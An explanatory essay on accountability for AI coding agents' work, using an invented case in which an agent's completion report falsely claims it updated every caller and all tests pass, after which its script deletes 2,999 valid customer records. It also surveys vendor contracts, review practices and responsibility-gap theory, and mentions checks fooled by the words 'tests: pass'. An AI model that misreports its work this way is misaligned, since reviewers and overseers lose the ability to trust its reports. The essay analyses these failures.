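# Who Owns the Code and Decisions of AI Agents in Companies, and When Their Completion Reports Can Be Trusted

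## What an agent leaves behind and what it means to own it

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task in several steps by using tools to edit files, run commands and call other programs. Companies use agents to write code, change live systems and make routine decisions. An artifact is anything an agent leaves behind that other people then rely on, such as a script, a configuration file or a record of a decision. Agents commonly end a task with a completion report, which briefly describes what they did, checked and achieved. Companies that use agents need to know who is responsible for the artifacts and how far they can trust the reports, many of which turn out to be wrong in controlled tests.

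In this invented case, a developer at a mid-sized retailer asks an agent for a script that merges duplicate customer records. The agent adds a match key, made from the customer's email address, to every record. It also changes the shared function that creates records so that the programs calling it pass it the key. The script compares the keys, keeps one record from each matching group and deletes the others. The agent reports that it has updated every program that calls the function and that all tests pass. A colleague approves the change, and the script starts running every night. In the spring the developer leaves for another job. That summer a partner firm sends a file of 3,000 customers. The agent had missed the import program that loads the file, so the new records have blank match keys. That night the script treats them all as copies of one customer and deletes 2,999 valid records.

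One claim in the completion report was false, since a caller remained. The other was true but gave less assurance than it seemed to, because no test included a record with a blank key.

### From task to deployment

*Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) splits the path of a code change into nine events: task assignment, plan approval, authorship, pull request, checks, review, approval, merge and deployment. Suppose the retailer keeps its code on GitHub, a code-hosting platform, and uses GitHub's Copilot agent, whose documentation Farrag and Saber studied along with other material.

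The developer first writes an issue, a ticket describing the work, and assigns it to the agent. GitHub stores that assignment under the developer's name. The agent then produces a plan, which the developer can read in the session but does not have to approve. This was the easiest time for somebody to ask which programs create customer records.

Next the agent opens a branch, a separate copy of the code where changes do not yet affect anyone, and saves its work there in commits, which are sets of edits labeled with an author and a date. Copilot's commits name the agent as author and the human who assigned the task as co-author, and they link to the session log. When the work is ready, the agent opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the branch into the shared code. Colleagues see the diff, a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code. In the example, they also see the completion report,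 which the agent has pasted into the pull request's description.

The code then goes through automated checks, which include tests that run it on prepared inputs and often scans for security flaws. These checks cover only what somebody thought to test. By default, GitHub doesn't run them on Copilot's pull requests until a person with write access clicks a button. This is meant to get somebody to read the code first, but Farrag and Saber point out that the button works even if that person hasn't read it.

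Review means reading a change and commenting on it, while approval is the act that the platform stores, though people in a hurry often treat the two as the same. GitHub does not let the person who gave Copilot the task approve the resulting pull request, so in the example a colleague has to do it. The stored approval shows that someone with the authority to approve did so, but not what that person understood. This weakness is much older than agents. Farrag and Saber cite a study by Bacchelli and Bird, who sorted 570 review comments at Microsoft and found that only 14 per cent concerned defects, while 29 per cent proposed improvements to the code.

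Merging makes the change part of the shared code. Copilot cannot merge its own pull request, so a person has to, and in this case the developer did. Deployment then puts the merged code on the live system. A company can configure a rule that requires named reviewers to approve a deployment, but the retailer had not done so.

All nine events could fit into one afternoon. The damage came months later, when none of them was taking place and no gate (a control that holds work back until it is checked or approved) stood between the script and the records. In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026) argue that commits, reviews and protected branches were all designed on the assumption that the author would stay around and could explain the change later. (Both work at JFrog, which sells software-delivery tools, so they have a product interest in the diagnosis.) Once an agent's session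 ends, there is no colleague to ask. In the example the developer has gone too, so the only person left to ask is the reviewer, who read a diff half a year ago.

### Five things people call ownership

The morning after the deletion, someone at the retailer will ask who owns the script. A lawyer, an engineer and an angry sales director could all ask that question and want different answers.

| Sense of "own" | What it covers | Who holds it in the example |
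|---|---|---|
| Title | The property right: who may use, license or sell the script | The retailer, so far as the law grants any title |
| Authorship | Who wrote the script | The agent, with the departed developer as co-author |
| Duty to maintain | Keeping the script working as the systems around it change | The data team, which inherited the developer's code |
| Accountability | Explaining what happened and facing consequences for it | Nobody by name |
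| Liability | The legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty | The retailer, if its customers have a claim |

Legal title helps least in an emergency. The retailer can hold every right in the script and still not know whom to call. It also can't simply hold the vendor that supplies the agent responsible, because vendors' terms generally give the customer both the rights in the output and the responsibility for it.

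Authorship is a fact about the past, so it doesn't change when people leave or teams reorganise. The recorded author also depends on how the tool fills in the author field, so a different agent could have produced the same script under a different name.

The duty to maintain does move, sometimes through a single line in a reorganisation memo. The data team can repair the script by lunchtime, but it can't explain why anyone let a blank key count as a match, because nobody on the team was there at the time. Maintenance is therefore separate from accountability, and mixing them up is probably the most common confusion of the five, because engineers who say "we own that service" usually mean maintenance and their managers usually hear accountability.

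Approving a change is a narrower job than owning it, even though the colleague who approved it is an obvious person to blame. Kainan and Hershman keep the two roles apart in their proposed record format for agents' work. Every record must name an owner, whom they define as the accountable user, while the field for reviewers is optional. The retailer has the reviewer's name only because GitHub stored the approval, and nobody ever asked for an owner's name.

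The company as a whole can be liable. A court could order the retailer to compensate its customers without deciding which employee should have thought about blank keys.

### What being accountable requires

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public-administration scholar Bovens asked whether the officials and agencies of the European Union were accountable to anyone. He complained that the word "accountability" had come to mean almost any virtue in a government, and proposed a narrow definition. He defined it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum is whoever may demand an account, such as a superior, court, parliament or journalist. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These can be formal, such as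 a fine, or informal, such as a ruined reputation, and someone other than the forum may impose them.

Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires the possibility of consequences. Some think reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens holds that the possibility of sanctions, even if nobody ever imposes one, marks the difference between "non-committal provision of information and being held to account".

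By that test a completion report is information, because nothing happens to the agent if the report is false. This is true even though the agent can describe its work and answer follow-up questions while the session lasts, much as a colleague would. Osmani (2026) made the same distinction in *Own the Outer Loop*, a conference talk to software engineers. He said that agents can choose, route and merge within a policy, but "they cannot inherit the consequences". He wants a person to explain, before a change reaches users, why it should exist, why it is safe enough and what happens if it goes wrong.

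Better logs do not solve this problem. Suppose the retailer had kept the full transcript, with every message, tool call and result. Engineers could then see that the agent searched one folder for callers and never opened the import program. Bovens considers such transparency necessary for accountability but not sufficient, because it does not oblige anyone to explain the conduct to a particular forum.

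The definition only partly fits the people in the example. The retailer is the actor towards its customers, who can complain, leave or sue. Inside the company, the natural actor was the developer and the natural forum was the developer's manager, but that relationship ended with the job. The reviewer can still answer, but only for the decision to approve.

A company can avoid this by naming in advance an accountable owner who must explain the agent's work, has the authority to change or stop it, and faces the consequences if it fails. This definition adds authority to Bovens's list. He was writing about officials' own conduct, over which some control can be assumed, but an agent's owner may have no control over what it does. Someone who has to explain a nightly script and take the blame for it, but has no permission to switch it off, would meet most of Bovens's conditions without being able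 to prevent a failure.

### How much code this concerns

Google's chief executive, Pichai, wrote in *Cloud Next '26* (22 April 2026) that 75% of all new code at the company was "AI-generated and approved by engineers", up from 50% the previous autumn. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was merging as of May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, as a research preview in February 2025.

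Both companies report on themselves, and both sell the tools in question. The definitions they have published also differ. Anthropic counts lines merged to production that it can trace to Claude. It considers this count conservative because the tracing has gaps and some of the remaining lines come from other automatic generators rather than people. Its leaders have publicly used a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. Pichai gave no method for Google's April figure of 75%. For an earlier measure of code completion, Google divided the characters that developers accepted from AI suggestions by the sum of those characters and the ones they typed by hand, excluding pasted text. On that formula, a developer who accepts 300 characters, types 100 and pastes 400 scores 75%, although AI suggestions supplied only 300 of the 800 characters. It is unclear whether the April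 figure is based on a similar formula.

Later figures are higher but no easier to compare. Anthropic said in its stock-market listing prospectus that Claude accounted for more than 90% of "contributions" to its codebase in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) reports that the prospectus does not define a contribution and warns that no third party has verified several of the company's operating metrics. Outside the AI companies, agents opened over 40% of pull requests on GitHub in September, up from 17% in March, according to Rojas's *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (2026), which cites GitHub's annual report. These figures are second-hand and count proposed changes, some of which never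 become part of any product.

None of these measures records how closely anyone read the code. Pichai's phrase "approved by engineers" comes closest, and it refers to the same kind of approval the reviewer gave the merge script.

### Why a lower error rate does not assign responsibility

Better agents may not reduce the number of errors a company has to deal with, because that number is the number of changes multiplied by the errors per change. Suppose a company merges 1,000 changes a month, with five errors in every hundred changes, so it has 50 errors to answer for. A better model cuts the rate tenfold, to five in every thousand, but also makes changes so easy to make that the company merges 10,000 a month. It still has 50 errors a month.

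A tenfold rise in volume is plausible. Anthropic says its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though it concedes that lines of code almost certainly overstate the productivity gain. It also cites GitHub, which had about one billion commits in all of 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026, a pace of roughly 14 billion a year. Commits are a crude measure, and some of the growth may come from agents saving their work in smaller steps. But if the fourteenfold rise is taken at face value, errors per commit would have to fall by about 93% to keep total errors constant.

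Company claims about quality need the same multiplication. On Alphabet's third-quarter call, according to Free Press Journal's *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'*, Pichai credited a new model with helping teams ship 35 percent more code with 30 percent fewer errors. The article doesn't make clear whether he meant total errors or errors per unit of code. If he meant the total, the rate fell by almost half, but if he meant the rate, the total fell by only 5.5 percent (1.35 × 0.70 = 0.945).

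The 50 errors that remain are also harder to find than the old 50. If no change has more than one error, 1 in 20 changes used to contain one and now 1 in 200 does, so a reviewer has to read ten times as many changes to catch them all. Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck in its own work.

The error rate still matters a great deal. A better model might well have found the import program, and if the rate falls faster than the volume grows, fewer customers are harmed. But a retailer that cuts its errors from 50 a month to five still has to decide who will explain each of the five, and to whom. It could have decided this for the merge script on the day the developer gave notice, without a better model.

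## Arguments about who should answer for an agent's work

The retailer could have named someone to answer for the merge script, but people who write about agents disagree about who that should have been. Some would choose the developer who merged the code. Others would choose whoever decided that an agent could write such scripts and that one colleague's approval was enough. Some want the agent's vendor to share responsibility, and others would turn to the owner of the automated checks, because nobody can read every change any more.

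Hardly anyone argues that the agent itself should answer for its work. People usually quote a page of IBM training material, supposedly from 1979, which says that "a computer can never be held accountable" and so "must never make a management decision". Willison (2025) collected what is known about the page's origin in *A computer can never be held accountable*. A Twitter user posted the image in February 2017 and said that it came from internal training. Someone had found the page among their father's work documents, and a flood destroyed it in 2019. IBM's archivist searched several times and found nothing, although branch offices apparently often produced material that never reached the archives. The page may well be genuine, but the only evidence for its date and origin is one person's account.

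Its reasoning is also incomplete, because a manager who lets a computer decide can still answer for the decision. A commenter on Masley's blog rejected the premise itself, arguing that accountability exists only to change bad behaviour, and that training does this for an AI. But the retailer can't retrain the model, and a customer whose record has vanished wants an explanation and perhaps compensation, which retraining doesn't provide.

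### How responsibility goes missing

Philosophers were discussing this problem before language models existed. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), started from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, where control means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. From this he derived the usual rule that the operator is responsible while a machine works as the manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible when it doesn't. For example, someone who burns down their house with a candle is at fault, but if the candle explodes, its maker is at fault.

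Matthias thought that machines which learn during use break this rule. One of his examples is a lift system that keeps adjusting itself to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The building's owner gave no wrong command. The manufacturer could not have predicted the delay, since the system had changed its own settings after delivery. A system that learns by trial and error also has to make some errors. Nobody had enough control to deserve the blame, and Matthias called this a responsibility gap.

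Matthias's argument applies only partly to coding agents. A vendor can't predict everything an agent will do, and Matthias was especially concerned about programs that write programs, because they put a layer of machine-made code between the programmer and the result. But he also accepted that people can inspect and correct a system's rules when they are stored as readable symbols. The merge script was readable and learned nothing after the agent wrote it, so anyone who opened it could have checked how it handled blank keys. For code, then, the responsibility gap exists mostly because people lack the time and attention to inspect what agents write.

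Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) built a theory on that shortage in *The Responsibility Vacuum*. They define authority as the formal right to trigger a decision, and capacity as the ability to work out, in the time available, what the decision is based on and how it could fail. A responsibility vacuum exists when a decision has taken effect and no person or body had both authority and capacity for it.

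Romanchuk and Bondar compare G, the rate at which decisions arrive for approval, with H, the rate at which a reviewer can properly verify them. If a proper check takes 40 minutes, a reviewer can do 12 in an eight-hour day. If agents send 40 changes a day, the reviewer has only 12 minutes for each. They claim that once G exceeds H by some factor, which they call τ, review stops working as a check. In what they call ritual review, the reviewer then approves changes because the automated tests pass, and the platform stores the same approval as it would after a careful reading.

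They offer no data for this, and the sharp threshold is an assumption, since a reviewer with 12 minutes might still catch half the errors. The argument also depends on a condition they list, that the company favours throughput over careful checking, so it doesn't apply to a reviewer who may leave 28 changes until tomorrow. At the retailer, Romanchuk and Bondar's description would fit if the colleague had forty changes to review that afternoon, but if there were only two, approving the script was ordinary carelessness.

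The anthropologist Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, worried instead that people would find someone to blame but choose the wrong person. Someone is in a moral crumple zone when they take the blame for an automated system they had little control over. The term comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that here the person takes the damage and the machine's reputation is protected.

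Elish's best-known case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers, drawing on official statements, blamed human error. But a relief valve had jammed open, the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, and managers had left a recurring clog unresolved for weeks. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects that the public blamed them and not the people who had designed and run the plant.

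The person nearest to an accident doesn't always get the blame. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the operators could not have seen the malfunction, and that the story became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already blamed the manufacturer. Crumple zones form more easily right after a public accident, when people know who was nearest but not yet what went wrong. On the morning after the deletion, the retailer knows who the reviewer was but very little about the cause.

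### The person who merges the code

The strictest view is that whoever merges or runs an agent's work answers for all of it, as if they had written it. Osmani holds this view. He writes, "The model may write the line, but the Verdict is mine," and tells engineers that an agent's output is their own work and responsibility.

There is a good practical case for this, because the person who merges a change can stop it before it does any harm. If they know they will answer for everything in it, they have a strong reason to ask which programs create customer records, or to leave the change alone until they understand it. A company that really enforced the rule would never develop a responsibility vacuum, because its engineers would refuse work they had no time to check. Some professions already work this way. Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Redrawing the AI Map*, give the example of a lawyer, who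 remains responsible for a brief filed in court even if software found and verified every citation.

In the blog post *Who is liable for code written by LLMs?* (2026), the programmer Mark Seemann also expects individual developers to answer for the code, but he means this as a warning. He thinks the vendor will say it never intended the system to run unsupervised, and the manager will say the developer was the one paid to be technical. In his experience, organisations usually find their scapegoat at the bottom of the hierarchy. He cites James Robert Liang, an engineer who went to prison over Volkswagen's emissions scandal, which did not involve AI.

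Seemann's prediction is very close to a moral crumple zone. Defenders of the strict rule can reply that nobody forces engineers to approve code they haven't read. That is fair if engineers can refuse without consequences, but much less so if their manager counts merges. An engineer who must answer for code "as if they had written it" may also lack the understanding that writing it would have given them. Osmani himself cites a randomised trial by Anthropic in which engineers who used AI scored 50% on a comprehension quiz, against 67% for those who didn't.

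The rule makes the developer responsible for the merge script, but the developer left in the spring, so the retailer has nobody to call about it. The retailer could extend the rule to the colleague who approved the change, who still works there, or to the data team, which would then have to answer for a script it neither requested nor approved.

### The organisation that gave the agent its authority

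Donna Wilczek, chief product and technology officer at the software company Basware, says in ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?* (2026) that "accountability follows ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake." In her view, an executive who approves an agent's role answers for how that role is designed, and an employee who reviews one case answers for the decision they were actually able to make.

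This argument also rests on control. The developer controlled only one merge, while someone else at the retailer had decided, or failed to decide, whether a script that deletes customer records could go live without a named person approving the deployment. That person could have made every such script safer with one rule. On this view, the head of engineering, or whoever set the rules for agents' work, is the most accountable.

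The head of engineering can be responsible for the blank match key even if no executive could have foreseen it. It was enough to know that a script with permission to delete records might have a bug.

A more serious difficulty is that holding "the organisation" responsible can easily leave no individual responsible. Elish cites the philosopher Nissenbaum, who used the Therac-25 to illustrate "the problem of many hands": so many programmers and executives had contributed to the machine that it was hard to see what the key individuals had done. Daria Hvizdalova of the automation company Make, also speaking to ITPro, proposes bluntly that an agent shouldn't be running if "nobody's name is on it."

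Reviewers might also take less care if someone senior will answer for the result. Wilczek's division of responsibility is meant to prevent this by still holding reviewers responsible for what they could have caught. But someone has to establish how much time and information the reviewer had, and the company usually makes that judgement about itself, as Amazon did when it attributed an outage to user error.

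### The vendor that controls the model

Shelley McKinley, chief legal officer at GitHub, argues for "broad, shared responsibility" in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Agentic AI at Scale* (2025). She says the makers of agents should build in transparency and human oversight, and users should deploy them responsibly and monitor the effects. GitHub sells a coding agent, so McKinley is accepting duties for her own company, though design duties cost much less than paying for a customer's losses.

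The case for going further is about incentives. Suppose a fault in an agent costs each of 1,000 customers $5,000 a year, and the vendor could remove it for $1 million. The repair would save customers $5 million a year in total, but no single customer would pay $1 million to avoid a $5,000 loss, and none of them can change the model. If customers bear the whole loss, the vendor's only incentive to fix the fault is the risk of losing their business.

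By contrast, Jerry Caviston, chief executive of the data-archiving company Archive360, told ITPro that a vendor may share responsibility for a defect, but a company that has let an agent into its own systems can't pass the blame to the vendor afterwards. The vendor has never seen the retailer's import program and did not decide that the script could delete records unsupervised.

Hydari and Muzaffar argue that whether accountability can move to another firm along with the work depends on verification cost (the cost of finding out whether an output is correct, complete and defensible) and on how far contracts, professional rules and ordinary practice allow responsibility to pass between organisations. If checking is cheap and responsibility can move, a company can buy the work in as a component, as it might with data extraction from standard forms. If checking is expensive or responsibility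 can't move, outsiders can still do the work, but the company has to keep the evidence, the review and the sign-off. For example, an agent can gather documents for an audit, but the auditor must still answer for the conclusion.

Warranties, certification and insurance can shift a task from one category to the other, because the customer then relies on someone else's assurance instead of checking everything itself. These propositions are theoretical and nobody has yet tested them on companies, but they can be applied to the merge script. The agent reported that it had updated every caller when it had searched only one folder. That failure has little to do with the retailer's business, and an engineer could have exposed it easily by searching the rest of the code, so a vendor could plausibly offer a warranty against it. An outside insurer would find it much harder to cover a wrong decision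 about whether a blank key counts as a match, because the right answer depends on the retailer's own data.

Under Matthias's rule, the manufacturer is responsible only when a machine departs from its specification, and it is difficult to specify what an agent should do in every codebase. A vendor could still make a narrower promise, for example that a completion report will never describe a search the agent did not run. Checking the transcript would settle any dispute about whether the vendor had kept that promise.

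Even with a generous warranty, the retailer would still have to explain itself to its customers, because they gave their details to the retailer and will complain to it. Hydari and Muzaffar also warn that when a company moves work out but stays accountable for it, business rules end up in prompts and other informal instructions, with no owner, version history or tests. They call the resulting clean-up work rule debt. The retailer already had some if the developer's ticket was the only place where anyone there had written down when two customers count as the same person.

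### The owner of the checks

Osmani wants a person to take responsibility for every release, but he doesn't expect people to read everything. "The agent can ship more than you can review," he says. He would have people set the constraints, sample the output and decide what evidence to keep, while agents write and test the code within those constraints. He thinks a task should count as finished only when an independent check confirms it, not when the model reports that it is done.

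Romanchuk and Bondar reach a similar conclusion by elimination. They think a company has three options when its agents produce work faster than its reviewers can check it. It can slow the agents down and lose much of the benefit. It can let the system deploy without human approval and treat the consequences as the organisation's liability. Or it can make somebody responsible for the results of a whole batch or system, which preserves the speed and leaves a person to answer for the results, provided that person accepts that some errors will get through.

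For the merge script, such an owner might have set a rule that no automated job may delete more than 50 customer records a night without a person's approval. That rule would have stopped the job that summer, regardless of who wrote the script or whether anyone had read it. Even months later, an owner who had set no such limit could explain why, which is much easier to reconstruct than what a reviewer understood from a diff. This kind of responsibility also continues after the developer leaves.

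Automated checks miss problems nobody anticipated, and Romanchuk and Bondar argue that adding more of them can also make human review worse. They reason that a reviewer short of time turns to the evidence that is easiest to check, so each additional passing check draws attention away from the code, and people eventually lose the habit of reading it. Some checks also verify less than they appear to. Romanchuk and Bondar give the example of a program that accepts an agent's work if the output contains the words "tests: pass", whether or not any test ran. Seemann doubts that handing the testing to language models solves anything, because somebody still has to know that the product works as intended.

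This criticism applies mainly to checks that inform a human approver. A limit on deletions needs no one's attention until a job reaches it. But it would still allow 50 wrong deletions every night, and the owner could not satisfy the affected customers by showing that nearly all jobs run without errors. Matthias made the same point about the lifts in his example. The fact that 97% of them run close to their best performance does not rule out errors, so it does not settle who is responsible when one occurs.

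The retailer had no owner of checks to blame. Anyone who favours this arrangement would have to ask who should have appointed one, which leads back to the people who designed the process.

### Whether companies need new ways of managing

In 2025, MIT Sloan Management Review and the consultancy BCG asked a panel of academics and practitioners whether holding agentic AI accountable for its decisions and actions requires new management approaches. MIT Sloan Management Review reports that 69% agreed or strongly agreed and 25% disagreed. BCG's *What happens when AI stops asking permission* (2025) presents the 69% as the result of an executive survey, but the original article attributes it to the panel. The 1,221 executives answered a separate survey. The figure therefore reflects the opinions of invited experts and is weak evidence of what managers in general think.

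Those who agreed mostly pointed to agents' speed, autonomy and opacity. David Hardoon of Standard Chartered Bank thinks management models built for human-paced systems will miss errors. Jai Ganesh of Harman International, an electronics company, wants firms to define which decisions an agent may take, which data it may use and when it must refer a case to a person. Human employees have such limits too, as the article notes, but theirs can stay implicit because managers and workers use their judgement.

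Ben Dias, chief AI scientist at the company IAG, disagreed. He argued that managers routinely delegate to people whose decisions they can't fully predict, and stay accountable by setting boundaries and monitoring results. The comparison is useful but limited, because an employee who makes a bad decision usually has to explain it to the manager and may suffer for it, whereas an agent's manager must answer for the agent's decisions alone.

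Amit Shah of Instalily.ai went further and called the demand for new models a way to avoid naming one accountable human. He observed that society already governs fast and opaque systems, such as nuclear power and aviation. These examples are awkward for his argument because Elish's two main cases of misplaced blame, including the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, come from the same industries, and in both it was easy to name a human.

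The disagreement is probably smaller than it looks from the percentages. Some dissenters objected to the idea that software could be accountable, but several people on the other side also deny that it can be. Yan Chow of Automation Anywhere, who supported new approaches, noted that nobody can sue or imprison an AI. The quoted panellists disagreed about whether a company can hold people accountable with its existing methods, but hardly any of them wanted to excuse people from responsibility.

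### The facts that would decide between them

Making the person who merges the code answer for everything is reasonable only if a competent reviewer, given enough time, can find the errors. Some evidence from before agents suggests that careful review helps. Farrag and Saber cite work by McIntosh and colleagues on three software projects, Qt, VTK and ITK, where components whose changes had little participation in review had more defects after release, though this is a correlation. Osmani cites a less encouraging Wharton study, in which nearly three-quarters of people accepted an AI's answer when it was wrong.

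Companies can't easily tell from their approval rates which of these describes their reviewers. ITPro quotes Hvizdalova's rule of thumb that if people approve 99% of what an AI proposes, the approval is probably a rubber stamp. But if only 1 change in 200 contains an error, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5%. A company would learn more by adding known errors to the review queue and counting how many the reviewers catch.

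The reliability of completion reports affects almost everyone in the dispute. If the reports are accurate, reviewers can use them to decide where to look, and vendors can risk vouching for them. If they are often wrong, reviewers have to check the reports as well as the code, and automated checks must not rely on anything in the reports.

Wilczek's division of blame requires records of who checked what. Farrag and Saber found nothing in the product documentation they collected that would record whether a user had done the verification the vendor's terms require. GitHub's audit log records that someone submitted a review, but not the review's state. After a failure, a company with only these records could not tell whether the reviewer had read the script closely and missed the problem or had approved it without reading it carefully.

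Finally, whoever the company names must have the power to act. This is the easiest of these facts to establish, and the company can check it before an accident happens. When the developer left in the spring, the retailer could have asked someone on the data team to try switching off the merge script for one night.

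## What vendors' contracts and product documentation say

When the retailer signed up for the agent, it accepted the vendor's terms of service. Such terms divide responsibility between the vendor and the customer, but they leave the customer to decide which employee should answer for the agent's work.

Treude (2026), in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, compared the terms for nine coding tools, including ChatGPT, GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor and Replit. Two researchers independently read 14 policy documents, in the versions online on 12 February 2026, and discussed ambiguous clauses until they agreed. All nine vendors offered the bargain outlined earlier, in which users receive whatever rights the vendor has in the output and take responsibility for whether it is correct and legal. OpenAI, for example, assigns users its "right, title, and interest, if any" and tells them to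 evaluate the output for accuracy, with human review where appropriate. (The "if any" matters because a vendor can only hand over rights that exist, which depends on copyright law.)

Treude objects that these terms treat delegating work to an agent as ordinary tool use. Under them, a developer who lets an agent edit forty files has the same responsibility as one who accepts a single suggested line, even though the first developer probably won't read every edit. Some vendors now mention actions as well as text. Cognition's *Master Services Agreement*, the contract for its coding agent Devin, includes "actions" in its definition of output. Anthropic's consumer terms also define actions, but mainly to the user's disadvantage, since users accept the risk of those too.

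A completion report probably also counts as output. Anysphere's *Terms of Service*, which govern individual use of its coding tool Cursor, define "Suggestions" as code, outputs or other functions that the service returns. Users agree that they "will not rely on any Suggestion as a source of truth". On a plain reading, a user who relies on the Cursor agent's report that all tests pass breaks that agreement.

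### Who pays when something goes wrong

Vendors differ more on who pays for losses. Many of their terms include an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses, usually from claims by outsiders. The broadest that Treude quotes is Replit's, which requires users to cover any loss Replit suffers because of their use of the platform. JetBrains requires users to cover claims about their inputs and outputs, including combinations of these with other data. OpenAI instead protects enterprise customers against some claims about output, unless they disabled, ignored or failed to use its citation, filtering or safety features.

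Vendors also cap their liability. Anthropic's consumer terms limit its total liability to $100 or an amount based on what the user paid, whichever is greater. For individual Cursor users, Anysphere's cap is $100 or six months' fees, whichever is greater, so someone who pays $20 a month could recover at most $120.

Business customers get better terms, though these would not have helped the retailer much. Anysphere's *Master Services Agreement* requires the company to defend customers against claims that a suggestion infringes someone's intellectual property, unless the customer interfered with the safety filters, should have known that the code was likely to infringe, or had no right to the data it supplied. For most other claims, neither side owes more than the customer's fees for the previous 12 months. The exceptions include gross negligence and wilful misconduct.

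If the retailer had used Cursor, paid $24,000 a year and lost $200,000 from the deleted records, it could ordinarily recover no more than $24,000. It might well recover nothing, because the agreement separately excludes liability for lost data, revenue or profits and makes customers responsible for their own backups. Anysphere therefore accepts hardly any of the risk that the merge script deletes the wrong customer records, though it accepts much of the risk that the script copies someone else's code.

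In the agreement, Anysphere warrants that the service will work substantially as its documentation describes, but disclaims any warranty that suggestions are accurate or complete. The contract is therefore much weaker than the promise discussed earlier, that a completion report will never describe a search the agent did not run. Anysphere also assigns its own rights in suggestions, but not any intellectual property of its affiliates (it names SpaceXAI as one) that is embodied in the suggestions or used to generate them.

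These terms change often. Cursor replaced arbitration with lawsuits in Texas courts in August and revised its terms again on 4 September, according to *Change record* (2026) by ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' policies. ConductAtlas' *Cursor Terms of Service* reports that a later saved copy matched the September text, although the service had not run its identity check on that copy.

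### Comparing contracts with product documentation

Treude suggested tying responsibility to particular events in the workflow, such as approving a plan or merging a change. Farrag and Saber took up the idea by comparing vendors' contracts with their product documentation, which describes what an agent may do and what a person must approve. Their archive, collected by 16 August 2026, has 107 distinct documents (121 items, including duplicates). It covers Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Anthropic's Claude Code, along with GitHub's controls and 18 policy documents from seven vendors.

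For each of the nine events from task assignment to deployment, they recorded up to five things:

- **Authority:** who may act
- **Execution:** who acted, and under what name
- **Verification:** who must check the work, and whether anything forces them to
- **Consequence:** whether the vendor or the user bears responsibility under the terms
- **Record:** what evidence of the event remains

According to Copilot's documentation, for example, a person has the authority to merge the agent's pull request, the agent cannot merge it itself, and the merge event serves as the record.

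The entry for consequence does not vary between events because none of the contracts divides responsibility by event. Farrag and Saber searched all 18 policy documents for the vocabulary of the nine events. They found no matches for five events, including review and merge, and found the other four only in unrelated senses. "Approval", for example, meant approving a settlement or a payment method.

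Farrag first classified the mechanisms alone. A second person, who had not seen his labels, then classified 13 of them by whether each one blocks work until a check has happened, and 12 of those 13 by whether a person performs the check. The two agreed on 12 of 13 mechanisms for the first question and 11 of 12 for the second. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect, was 0.81 and 0.75. These figures are rough because there were so few mechanisms, and their confidence intervals are 0.44 to 1 and 0.28 to 1.

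Both disagreements were about the rule that Copilot cannot approve or merge its own pull request. The second coder could not find the quoted sentence in the archive because the download of that page had failed. Farrag and Saber then retrieved the page and confirmed the quotation.

Their claims that something was undocumented held up much worse. Readers who had not made these claims refuted five of the eight. Saber, who joined the project after the first coding, refuted four by reading each vendor's full set of pages, and a later audit refuted the fifth. In one case, the first coding found nothing that stopped Claude Code from merging a change, but a page on one of its modes described such a block. The other three claims held up, one with a substantial qualification.

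Farrag and Saber deserve credit for publishing these errors, which show how easily a careful reader can miss one sentence in a vendor's documentation. Their paper has not been peer reviewed, and only 44 of the 116 entries in the full map had a second reading. Both used Claude in preparing the paper, although Claude's maker, Anthropic, is one of the vendors they studied. They state that a person made or checked each of their own coding decisions.

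### Cursor's terms and its approving agent

Clause 1.4 of Anysphere's terms for Cursor makes users responsible for evaluating suggestions and for the risks of using them. Schneider (2025), in *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts*, dates the warning about those risks to June 2025. Another clause makes users solely responsible for the results of a feature that runs code without anyone reviewing it. Both clauses have the same wording in the online terms as in the version of 13 August 2026 that Farrag and Saber quoted, and the business agreement contains close equivalents.

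Cursor also sells PR Routing & Approval, which does some of this evaluating itself. It estimates a pull request's risk and can approve the request if it meets the company's criteria and falls below the company's maximum risk level. It withholds approval if an AI reviewer has reported a problem that needs a person's attention. Cursor warns that the product doesn't replace a full code review. But in 32 archived items of Cursor documentation, Farrag and Saber found no general requirement for a person to approve an agent's changes before they are merged.

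On an ordinary reading of the contract, a customer can delegate the evaluation and still be responsible for it, much as a company is responsible for accounts that its bookkeeper prepares. However, GitHub's documented record of an approval does not show whether a person or Cursor's classifier made the judgement. An agent with approval rights can also dismiss a person's review.

This product might have approved the merge script, depending on the criteria. A short change with passing tests might look low-risk, so the retailer would have needed to think of requiring human review for anything that deletes customer records.

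Companies have used bots for years to approve or merge code changes, but those bots follow fixed rules. A bot may merge a library update without assessing the code, because the version number marks the update as minor and the tests pass. Cursor's product assesses the particular change before approving it, a combination that Farrag and Saber think is new.

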